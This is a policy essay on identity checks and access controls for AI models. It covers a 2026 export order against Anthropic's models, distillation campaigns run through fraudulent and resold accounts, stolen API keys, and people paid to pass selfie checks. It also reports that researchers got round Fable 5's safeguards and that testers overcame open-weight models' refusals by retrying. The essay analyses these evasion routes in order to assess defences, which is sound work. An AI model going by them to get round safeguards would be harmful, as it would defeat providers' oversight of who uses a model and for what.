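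A data centre operator therefore has to find out who ultimately owns its large customers. This is difficult for the same reasons Anthropic has found, but there are far fewer companies to investigate. The operator can check the company without checking every employee, because whether it needs a licence under this part of the rule doesn't depend on the nationality of the engineers who use the chips.

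### The June 2026 ban on foreign users

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way round some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

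On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

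The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's discovery was. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the administration thought Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. Anthropic said the method gave access to routine defensive work and none of Mythos 5's special abilities. It repeated the exploit test on eight other models, some of them much weaker, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

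Anthropic disabled both models for all users that day. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Anthropic's other models stayed available.

Anthropic had been checking some users' identities since April, but those checks would not have been enough. Most users had never been checked, and a driving licence, which Anthropic accepts, usually doesn't show citizenship. Even a passport would not always have shown whether the order applied to someone, because the order's definition of a foreign national left out lawful US residents, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out. A French citizen settled in the US might have been free to use Fable 5 despite having only a French passport. To apply the order correctly, Anthropic would have needed evidence of immigration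 status as well as identity.

Business customers were a harder problem. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company might break the rules if foreign employees or contractors used the models indirectly, or if its software automatically sent their requests to the models. An insurer with a claims tool would have had to establish every claims handler's status and block some of them before their requests reached Anthropic. Anthropic could have asked the insurer to promise this, but could not have told from a request whether the insurer was keeping the promise.

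A rule that depends on who the user is has to be enforced when someone uses the service, but Anthropic's access system identified accounts and keys, not the people using them. China's game regulator had the national identity system in place before it limited minors' playing hours in 2021, so companies could enforce the limits, though imperfectly, without closing their games to everyone.

### How Anthropic's customers regained access

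Mythos 5 came back online first. On 26 June, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

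This version was much easier to apply because Anthropic no longer had to know anyone's nationality, only whether an account belonged to a listed organisation. Each organisation could decide which of its employees used the model. This approach would have helped little with Fable 5, which Anthropic sold to the general public.

The government withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained limited to selected organisations. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, and it blocked Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. Blocked requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8. The company accepted that the classifier would also stop more harmless programming work. It made four commitments to the government:

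- early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test them before release
- quick notice of serious ways round the safeguards and of patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint security research
- work on a shared, voluntary standard for the industry

Anthropic did not mention identity checks in its account of how access returned. Its new privacy policy, which covers such checks, took effect in July, but the company had started checking users two months before the directive. The letter of 26 June also mentions a commitment to work on "protocols and standards" without giving details, so a private agreement can't be ruled out. But from what both sides have published, better safeguards and closer cooperation, which apply to users of every nationality, seem to have satisfied the government.

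### Whether using a model counts as an export

The directive depended on treating a conversation with a model as an export. Under US law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the Bureau had said in published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software, without a transfer of the underlying technology, was not an export. Mayer Brown called the government's position novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It added that the Remote Access Security Act, then pending in Congress, reflected lawmakers' judgment that the Bureau would need more authority to control remote access.

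Harvard Law Review's essay is also sceptical. A person who uses Fable 5 sees its answers but never its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The government could reply that a rival might use those answers for distillation. The essay compares this to software, where an expert can sometimes work out the original code from the finished program. Under export rules, giving the finished program to a foreigner in the US doesn't count as releasing the code, so possible distillation seems a weak reason to treat a model's answers differently.

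Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the directive and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

If the House bill became law and the government classified a model as a controlled item, the Bureau would have a much stronger claim to regulate who may use the model from abroad. But Anthropic would still have the practical problem it faced in June, so it would probably shut the model down for everyone again if it received another immediate order based on nationality.

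## Resold, shared and stolen access to AI models

In June 2026 Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, although in February it had announced finding about 24,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to three Chinese AI laboratories. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but many people there were using it anyway, often without opening their own accounts.

People an AI company wants to keep out have three main ways to get access. They can open an account under false pretences, for example by lying about where they are. They can use an account that a genuine customer has shared, rented out or sold. Or they can use a password or key stolen from a company. Only the shared or rented account closely matches the borrowed game account, because its holder is genuine and knowingly lets someone else use it.

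Access resellers pass other people's requests to a model through accounts they control, and they get those accounts in all of these ways. A programmer in Beijing who pays a reseller may not know whether a request goes through a fake account, a stranger's subscription or a key stolen from a bank. Press reports about resold access often omit this detail too, so it is hard to say how common each route is.

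### The fraudulent accounts Anthropic found

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reports that three laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, together had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which Anthropic believes they used for distillation. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges, Moonshot for over 3.4 million, and DeepSeek, the best known of the three, for just over 150,000, or about 1%.

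The laboratories mostly wanted examples of Claude reasoning, writing code and using software tools. DeepSeek also asked for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

The accounts averaged a little under 700 exchanges each, which a programmer who uses Claude all day could plausibly reach in a week or two. So a single account might not have looked unusual. Anthropic spotted the campaigns from patterns across many accounts, such as nearly identical requests arriving at coordinated times.

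The average number of exchanges per account differed widely between the campaigns. Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts, so each must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges. Under a limit like OpenAI's of one account per checked person, 24,000 accounts would require 24,000 people, but Moonshot could have run its whole campaign with fewer than a thousand.

The laboratories got much of their access from commercial resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one account, a new one took its place. Anthropic doesn't make clear how many of these accounts are among the 24,000 it linked to the laboratories.

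It also doesn't break the accounts down by type of fraud. According to *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026), a new user at the time needed a phone number, a foreign payment card and a matching billing address. Most users never had to show an identity document or their face. The nearest equivalent in Chinese games is the period when made-up identity numbers still worked.

Anthropic nevertheless traced some of the accounts. It linked DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and it matched information attached to Moonshot's requests with the public profiles of senior staff. It found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its requests to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic says that it has high confidence in all three attributions and that other companies saw some of the same activity. It hasn't published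 the underlying records, so outsiders can't check these claims.

On 10 June, Anthropic wrote to two senior members of the Senate Banking Committee about a later, larger campaign. Reuters saw the letter, and Freifeld (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* that operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, had more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts over 45 days. That is about 1.7 times as many exchanges as in the three earlier campaigns combined. Each account averaged only about 26 exchanges a day.

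Alibaba had no comment, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic's figures may well be right, but they are its own count, and it had reasons to publicise the case. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and cheap imitations of Claude could take its customers. In its letter, Anthropic asked for penalties against companies that distil its models without permission. It also wanted clearer competition rules so that American laboratories could share more information about distillation, a problem that Egan and Heim had expected cloud providers to face.

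### Washington's accusations and China's replies

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to copy American models. According to the memo, these campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* reports that Kratsios also thought distillation could remove a model's safeguards.

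In the memo, the government promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate and develop best practices, and look for ways to hold the foreign entities accountable. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, expected these steps to help somewhat but not to stop the campaigns, because Chinese laboratories had too much to gain. The Alibaba campaign fits this prediction, since it began the day before the memo and continued for six weeks after it. Uren thought restricting chip exports would do more.

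Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes a stronger measure, a bill that a House committee advanced on 22 April. The bill would create a public list of the entities responsible and authorise sanctions against them. Sanctions could hurt a company even if it used only accounts in other people's names, as long as the government could identify the company.

In September, the NSA (the US electronic intelligence agency), the FBI and CISA (the government's cybersecurity agency) published a joint advisory accusing six companies of distillation. These were the four that Anthropic had already named, plus StepFun and Z.AI. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that the companies have allegedly used billions of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, since at least late 2024. The targets included models from Anthropic, OpenAI,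 Google and xAI. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' AI development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million had suggested that a company could build a leading model very cheaply. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that, according to US agencies, this figure leaves out the cost of data that DeepSeek obtained through malicious distillation.

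The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese government's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered them. They also acknowledged that distillation is a common and legitimate technique, but they objected to companies doing it without permission, on a very large scale and through accounts that hid who was using them.

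The Chinese embassy in Washington called the April accusations "pure slander", according to Uren. In September, embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. A more detailed commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that the campaign against distillation is a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in models that anyone can download.

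The United States may well have that motive, but it doesn't explain the accounts. In its reported replies, the embassy dismisses the accusations as a whole without addressing particular campaigns. The American evidence also has a weakness, because the most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses.

### Ordinary customers of the resellers

Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, argues that most of the resellers' market consists of people who simply want a better or cheaper model, including students, professors, programmers and hobbyists. Some businesses also use resellers for internal work or build the access into their own products. In Qian's view, Anthropic and the White House misunderstood the resellers by treating them as something a few laboratories had designed for distillation.

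Anthropic's description is closer to Qian's than this criticism suggests. Anthropic called the resellers commercial services and said one mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests. But the larger market matters for judging identity checks, because a check that kept out every laboratory could still leave many ordinary users on other people's accounts.

Evidence about the size of the market is mostly anecdotal. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* describes a Beijing office building where, according to one occupant, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude. IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026) relays an October report that the trade had expanded rapidly. Neither article gives the number of users. Qian points out that Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person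 in April 2026 and hints that people in China account for some of it. That is plausible, but Singapore's many technology companies may also explain the high use.

Some resold access is very similar to a rented game account. A genuine customer may sell an allowance that would otherwise go unused, or several people may share one flat-rate subscription. The account holder's name and payment details can be real. In both cases, holders seem to want to earn a little money from something they aren't using.

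Other accounts come from people who register in bulk or pay with stolen cards. Qian found it difficult to verify what share involves stolen cards, and nobody seems to have measured how much resold access comes from account holders who share it willingly. This is a serious gap for any comparison with games, because an identity check at sign-up could remove many fake accounts but few willingly shared ones.

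Resellers often charge 70% to 90% less than Anthropic, which attracts customers who might otherwise put up with a weaker model. But buyers don't always get the model they pay for. Qian cites researchers at CISPA, a German information security institute, who tested 17 resellers and found that many substituted other models. Access sold as Google's Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with about 84% for the official service. Customers with simple tasks may never notice the substitution. Children who rented game accounts ran a similar risk of being cheated.

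Resellers can also read everything that passes through their systems, including any private company code a programmer sends. Some Chinese developers warn that resellers could use such information for fraud or blackmail. Developers also say some resellers sell their records of requests and answers as training data, though Qian couldn't confirm who buys them or how often.

If laboratories do buy these records from the resellers, they could distil Claude without holding an account. Checking every customer's identity wouldn't reveal the laboratories, because the requests would come from ordinary programmers using the resellers' access for ordinary work.

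### Whether resold accounts have passed an identity check

The campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February took place before its document and selfie checks began in April 2026. They show that people could get many accounts when most users didn't have to provide a document, but they aren't evidence that anyone has got past the later checks.

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June, so it is more tempting to treat it as evidence of failure. But Anthropic hasn't said whether it asked any of the holders of those 25,000 accounts for a document. Suppose Anthropic checks a share *c* of a reseller's accounts, and a share *p* of the checked accounts pass. If it closes only those that fail, the share that remains open is:

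1 − *c* + *cp*

If Anthropic checked 5% of the accounts and nobody passed, 95% would still be open. Every check would have worked, but the reseller would hardly have noticed. If Anthropic checked every account, the share still open would equal the pass rate, *p*, and an account that stayed open would be good evidence that somebody had passed the check.

Outsiders know neither *c* nor *p*. Anthropic has said it checks a small subset of users, though it probably flags resellers' accounts more often than most other accounts. Qian could still use Claude in mainland China in May without triggering the check.

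CyberScoop reports that the agencies' September advisory listed Fable 5 among 18 American models that Moonshot had distilled. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, so at least some of Moonshot's access came after the checks had begun. The reported allegations don't show whether any account involved had passed a check.

Qian reported in May, based on informal conversations and desk research, that intermediaries recruit real people to pass identity checks for others. If this happens often, it is the closest equivalent in AI to a grandparent passing a face scan for a child. The important difference is that the person passing the check is a stranger who wants to be paid.

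More specific reports appeared in November. *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес* (Antipov, 2026) retells an Indonesian news outlet's story about a viral post on a Chinese social network. The user who posted it claimed to have offered villagers in Sumatra cash to go through an identity check so that their Claude accounts could be resold. A Hong Kong news outlet also found advertisements for accounts in the names of Indonesian residents, at 350 to 2,400 yuan depending on the plan. The sellers didn't promise that the accounts would stay open. Nobody has independently confirmed a completed sale connected with the post, and the user may just have wanted attention.

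A similar trade has reportedly appeared in Russia. Antipov (2026), in *Российский IT спасают мигранты со строек. Без них Claude не открывается*, describes intermediaries who charge 4,000 to 5,000 roubles to get a customer through the check with the help of Central Asian migrants. Antipov does not say how many customers they had or how many accounts stayed open.

| Evidence | When the access or offers occurred | What it shows about Anthropic's check |
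|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns | Before the end of February 2026 | Nothing, because the check did not yet exist |
| Alibaba campaign | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Large-scale access continued, but nobody has said whether any account passed |
| Moonshot's alleged use of Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 or later | Some access continued, but nobody has said whether any account passed |
| Accounts in Indonesian residents' names | Reported in November 2026 | Sellers offered accounts, with no confirmed sale linked to the viral post |
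| Migrants passing checks in Russia | Reported in November 2026 | Intermediaries sold help with the check, with no count of successes |

Fraud statistics from Persona, the company that handles the checks, probably leave out paid helpers, because a helper's selfie would be real. In the first half of 2026, Persona analysed more than 27 million selfies that it had rejected for signs of fraud at companies in many industries. In 86.2% of these cases, somebody had shown the camera a fake image or another imitation. In September, Persona introduced a way to re-examine suspicious checks, but Antipov writes that outsiders don't know whether Anthropic uses it or how well it finds paid helpers.

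The check seems to keep some people out. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports complaints from people whose accounts Anthropic blocked after they showed Russian documents. They were the easiest to find because they used their own documents. Some of them may now be buying other people's.

A wider check would probably affect small buyers and large laboratories differently. At the lowest advertised price of 350 yuan, 25,000 accounts would cost 8.75 million yuan, which a company like Alibaba could easily afford. A student might find 350 yuan too much, especially for an account that Anthropic could close the next day. But anyone running a campaign that large would also have to find thousands of willing people, replace those whose accounts Anthropic closed, and keep the arrangement quiet. I'd also expect the price to rise if demand grew that much.

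People who lend their faces for identity checks also take risks. Qian warns that they could be left with the legal consequences if criminals reuse their documents and images to open fraudulent financial accounts. Unlike a grandmother who can see what her grandchild is doing with her phone, a villager who sells an account has no practical way to find out who is using it.

Anthropic could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how many of the accounts it closes for resale had already passed its check and how many it had never checked. Without the second figure, a small number of passes could mean either that the check works or that Anthropic rarely uses it on resellers.

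### Access stolen from companies

Someone who steals a working key from a company doesn't need to pass an identity check, because the provider already treats the key as a customer's. *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (Markovic, 2026) reports findings from Google's threat intelligence group and Mandiant, a security company Google owns. Mandiant responded to several such thefts in 2026. The victims were in financial services, retail, technology and transport, across North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region.

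Thieves using stolen access to AI models sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and some bills reached as much as $1 million before the thieves lost access. One thief made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours, leaving the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million.

*Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes several incidents in which thieves turned on AI model services that the company holding the account had never activated. Such a company might know exactly which of its employees were allowed to use AI and still receive a very large bill for someone else's use.

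Often, one group breaks into companies and another sells the access. Google's researchers found that some resellers collect stolen keys and offer them to subscribers. One charged about $60 a month for unlimited use, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost $100 to $250. The researchers concluded that the reseller could profit only by using stolen keys. To cover a one-month bill of nearly a million dollars itself, it would have needed about 16,000 subscribers.

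Stolen access tends to be less reliable than access that an account holder provides willingly. The $60 service announced several outages, probably because victims had discovered the break-ins and cancelled their keys. A person who rents out an account has no such reason to cancel it. Anthropic's move away from long-lived keys for some cybersecurity customers should also hinder thieves more than resellers who get access from willing account holders.

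These cases show that a criminal can use a model in a business's name even after the AI company has correctly verified that business. They don't show how common theft is, because Mandiant investigated only a few incidents, and companies usually hire it after noticing that something is wrong. Small thefts may go undetected, while the largest bills attract the most attention.

John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told Sugue that securing these resources would also protect other people from "a deluge of cheap, autonomous attacks". On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illicitly resold access. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre did not consider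 them a new kind of attack and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them.

The centre didn't say how much of the resold access came from stolen keys and how much from shared or fraudulent accounts, or how many attackers relied on resellers. Attackers who used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had no account for an AI company to check.

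## How far the comparison between games and AI holds

Like the checks on Chinese games, an AI company's identity check at sign-up can't stop an adult who is willing to pass it for somebody else. The comparison is much less useful for predicting how much account lending will happen with AI and how much harm it will do. One AI account can serve far more people than a game account, but an AI company can also see far more of what those people are doing.

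### Lenders and what they risk

Minors in China could borrow a relative's identity at home for free, and the surveys found that far more children did this than paid a stranger for one. Demand was also huge, because the limits apply to all minors who play online games in China, and Feng and colleagues cite a figure of 108 million.

Whether AI users can borrow accounts as easily as gamers depends on whom a check is meant to keep out. Teenagers can ask their parents and grandparents, as young gamers do. Relatives are much less useful to people shut out because of the country they are in, since most of their relatives live there too. A programmer in Shanghai, for example, needs a contact abroad or has to pay somebody.

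AI may have fewer willing account lenders than games, but resellers make each lender available to many more people. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman et al., 2026) describes reselling businesses that advertise openly and take payment in yuan. Their customers don't have to know or trust the account holder.

The risks to the lender differ too. A grandmother who lends her identity card for a game risks very little, as long as the child can't reach her bank account. China's verification system lets one adult's card support any number of accounts, but OpenAI lets each person complete its identity check for only one account or organisation. A developer who lends that account could lose access needed for work and might have to pay for other people's requests.

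This should make people who value their accounts reluctant to lend them. It doesn't deter people who would never use the model anyway, such as the villagers in Sumatra who were reportedly offered cash, and such people are probably also the cheapest to recruit.

Governments could make the trade riskier for intermediaries. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* proposes an executive order that would let the US sanction the operators of reseller networks used for distillation, along with individual executives and engineers. Large resellers with assets or suppliers abroad might take that threat more seriously than small ones that deal only in yuan.

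### How many people can use one account

Normally, only one player can use a game account at a time. An owner who rents it out by the hour can have at most 24 customers a day and can't play while a customer is using it.

An API account has no such limit, because software sends the requests, and this is where AI is most exposed to the borrowed-account problem. Suppose a provider lets an account run 20 requests at once, each request takes ten seconds, and each customer sends 50 a day. One account could then serve nearly 3,500 customers. These numbers are invented, and real accounts have limits on speed and spending, but the gap between 24 and 3,500 is so wide that the API account would still serve more people under much less generous assumptions.

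The known distillation campaigns used accounts far less heavily than this, probably because heavy use attracts attention. In the Alibaba campaign, for instance, the average account had no more exchanges a day than one person could plausibly have. Anthropic says resellers spread their traffic across its API and other companies' clouds so no single ban can cut them off.

An identity check is more useful against this pattern than against one overloaded account, because a reseller that needs thousands of lightly used accounts must find thousands of people to pass the check instead of one. Detection and identity checks therefore work better together, since detection forces resellers to use more accounts and the check makes each account harder to get.

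### What the company can ask for and see

When Tencent suspects that a child is using an adult's account, it can interrupt the game and ask for a face scan, because the player is holding a phone with a camera. An AI company could do the same to somebody typing in a chat window, but not to a piece of software. Even if it asked the account holder for a new selfie, a willing holder would pass while the software went on sending other people's requests. If an insurer's claims tool has 200 users, no single face would be the right one to check.

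AI companies have something better than a face scan, though, because they receive the text of every request, and that text often contains what they are worried about. A game company sees when an account plays, for how long and what it spends. A child's match may look like an adult's, and the state wants to limit the playing itself. Cloud companies are somewhere in between. Heim and colleagues say that these companies can't see what a customer's code is doing, but that their records can connect computing use to a real customer after an incident.

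Reading requests lets a company judge how people use an account without knowing who they are. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt is unremarkable on its own, but it suggests distillation when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at the same narrow ability. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods, which helped to show that they were connected. Anthropic has built classifiers to detect such patterns and tightened its checks on the education, security research and start-up programmes that people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts.

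An AI company can also refuse a dangerous task no matter who asks. If a model reliably declines to help with a biological weapon, it doesn't matter whether the person asking borrowed the account. Game companies have no equivalent option, because they can't turn children away without first finding out which players are children.

Refusals offer less protection in the cybersecurity programmes, where vetted customers face fewer safeguards. A borrowed credential is most harmful there because it gets the borrower past both the identity check and some of the refusals.

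### What one success costs society

If a game limit stops 90% of the children who would otherwise evade it, the state gets roughly 90% of the benefit it wanted, because each child who still evades it plays a few more hours and mostly affects their own life. For the same reason, even the modest fall in casual play after 2021 counts as a partial success. Distillation is similar, since a company that gets half as many answers has half as much training data.

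Some misuse of AI doesn't add up in this way. If *n* people try to get access, and each has an independent chance *p* of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A success rate that would be excellent for a game limit might hardly reduce the risk of a disaster that one person could cause with AI. Suppose 100 people each try once to get past an identity check. If the check stops 90% of attempts, somebody will almost certainly get through. If it stops 99%, there is still a 63% chance that somebody does, and at 99.9% the chance is about 10%. Getting access is still a long way from causing a disaster, because the person also needs a useful answer and the skill to act on it.

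### What a working account costs

A simple model shows whom a check affects most. If a working account costs *c* and delivers *v* units of use before the provider blocks it, evasion adds *c*/*v* to the cost of each unit. Someone who wants *u* units has to buy enough accounts to cover them, so the total extra cost is:

*c* × (*u*/*v*, rounded up to a whole number)

Suppose an account costs $30. Evasion adds 10% to the price of use if the provider blocks the account after $300 of use, and 200% if the provider blocks it after $15. For a heavy user, the faster blocking is equivalent to raising the price of an account from $30 to $600, but someone who needs only one answer pays $30 either way.

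That last result holds only for someone who buys a whole account. A reseller can divide the cost among its customers, so someone who wants $1 of use pays an extra 10 cents in the first case and $2 in the second. Game accounts rented by the hour work the same way.

The model also explains why relatives' accounts are such a problem for the game limits. A child pays nothing for a grandmother's account and may be able to use it for years, so *c*/*v* is close to zero.

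For resold access to Claude, the extra cost currently seems to be negative. Resellers couldn't sustain the steep discounts Qian found if they paid the official price and also paid to replace accounts, so they must be getting access for less or delivering a weaker model. In these cases *c*/*v* is part of the reseller's costs, and the customer may never notice it.

Identity checks are worth more when the safeguards behind them are already strong. Suppose a user loses an account, priced at *c*, with each forbidden request, and each request has a chance *s* of getting a useful answer. The expected cost of one answer is then *c*/*s*. If safeguards let through 1% of requests, one answer costs an expected $3,000 with $30 accounts, and an identity check that triples the price of accounts raises this to $9,000. If safeguards let through half, the same check raises the expected cost only from $60 to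 $180. The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which may be wrong in either direction. A good safeguard may block the same request every time, while a persistent user may learn from each failure.

### Four people who want access

The table applies the $30 account to four people. All the figures are invented, and the teenager borrows an account for nothing.

| Who wants access | Use wanted | Extra cost if accounts last for $300 of use | Extra cost if accounts last for $15 of use |
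|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager with a willing parent | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Developer in an unsupported country | $300 over three months | $30 (1 account) | $600 (20 accounts) |
| Company distilling a model | $3 million | $300,000 (10,000 accounts) | $6 million (200,000 accounts) |
| Person seeking help with a weapon | One answer | $30 (1 account) | $30 (1 account) |

The curious teenager who wants to use an adults-only AI service is the closest match to a young Chinese gamer. A willing parent can pass the check in a few minutes, so the check *merely records*, and it records the parent instead of the teenager. It excludes only teenagers who can't find an adult to help and can't or won't pay a stranger. Nobody has published a survey of how often teenagers borrow AI accounts, so the high rates in Chinese games are the best available warning. Those rates may be too high for AI, because a Chinese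 child who wants a fourth hour of play in a week needs an adult's account, while a teenager who wants help with homework can probably find another service that doesn't check.

The check currently *delays* the developer in an unsupported country, who has to find a reseller, put up with interruptions and start again when an account disappears. Many evidently think this is worth the trouble. In WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, academics and engineers in China say they prefer Claude to Chinese models for generating code. If access cost $600 for three months, many would presumably change their minds, so faster blocking could turn the delay into *pricing out*. However, a developer's requests are hard to single out because they look like any other programmer's.

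The company distilling a model would probably pay $300,000, or even $6 million, if it thought the answers would save it a year of work. Recruiting enough people would be harder. With one account per checked person, it would need 10,000 helpers in the first case and 200,000 in the second, and some of them would talk. Checking every account would therefore delay such a company and, combined with fast detection, might stop the largest campaigns. The checks could also produce useful records, since the paid helpers would give investigators more people to question.

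Of all users, someone seeking help with a weapon cares most about succeeding and least about what an account costs. An identity check only records this person, and if the account came from a stranger, the record may not lead to them. The check may still deter someone who would otherwise have used their own name. The model's refusal to help could stop the person seeking a weapon, and it works the same way on an anonymous account. A serious project would probably take many questions over weeks rather than a single answer, and each question gives the company another chance to notice.

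### Ways round that need no account

Some people can avoid the check completely by using a service that doesn't have one, as young Chinese gamers did. In the survey by Feng and colleagues, about 15% of those who had gamed as minors had played on international platforms. Others played pirated copies of popular games on private servers that had no limits.

These substitutes had disadvantages. Connections to foreign platforms were slower, and some platforms also required identity details. A few interviewees ended up on fake platforms, including one that stole a player's password. A foreign platform also doesn't help a child who wants to join classmates in a game that runs only on Chinese servers.

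For AI, the equivalent is an open-weight model. Its main disadvantage is that it trails the frontier, by about three to eight months according to recent estimates. The estimates differ mostly because researchers tested different skills and models.

The most recent general estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones is also the smallest. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the first publicly available closed model to get the same score on a broad index. The closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found an average gap of four months in the first part of 2026. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing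 AI models, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in its own tests that spring.

The gap in cybersecurity seems to be somewhat larger. In mid-2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, found that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used different tests and put the gap at 6 to 7 months. The gap may therefore have stopped narrowing, though the two results aren't directly comparable.

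Developers can also choose to widen the gap. Before releasing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). The 93-day figure may therefore make the model look closer to the frontier in hacking than it is. All these comparisons also leave out the stronger models that leading laboratories have built but not released.

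A gap of a few months can make a large difference in practice. One of AISI's tests is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. NIST (2026) reports that Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models then available to the public succeeded in six and seven. The simulated network had no active defenders, so even the better scores don't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

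Open-weight models are also often cheaper. AISI calculated that, at advertised prices, a long run on this kind of test cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's older models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model made less progress. In the cost model, *c* is zero for open-weight models and the price of each unit is lower, but the user gives up some quality.

For someone with bad intentions, the lack of supervision may matter more than the price. Once the weights are public, the developer can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model, and people who have the weights can often train it to stop refusing requests. AISI's testers found that safeguards hardly hindered them. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals with a few repeated attempts.

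People may still need an account to use a very large model, however. AsiaOne describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a model in the 3-trillion-parameter class, which is far too big for an ordinary computer. Most people who want to run it will have to rent machines or use somebody else's service, and either provider may check their identity. Renters would still be far below the thresholds in the proposals for cloud customers, which concern training.

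The gap would affect each of the four people differently. The teenager would hardly notice it. The developer can do a lot of work with an open-weight model but often wants something better. The distilling company gains little from a model that is no better than its own. The person seeking help with a weapon can use an open-weight model for anything it can already do. A check on a frontier model therefore withholds only the abilities that open-weight models still lack, and only until those models catch up.

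### Whether borrowing defeats the checks

People who think the checks are futile can point to Anthropic's bans on distillers' accounts, which other accounts replaced within hours, according to Just Security. The companies behind the campaigns expected a large benefit at almost no cost, and the article calls private defences a form of triage that can't change that incentive. A document check doesn't obviously change it either, because billions of adults have genuine documents and many would welcome a small payment for their use. Anyone who still can't get an account can wait a few months for an open-weight model.

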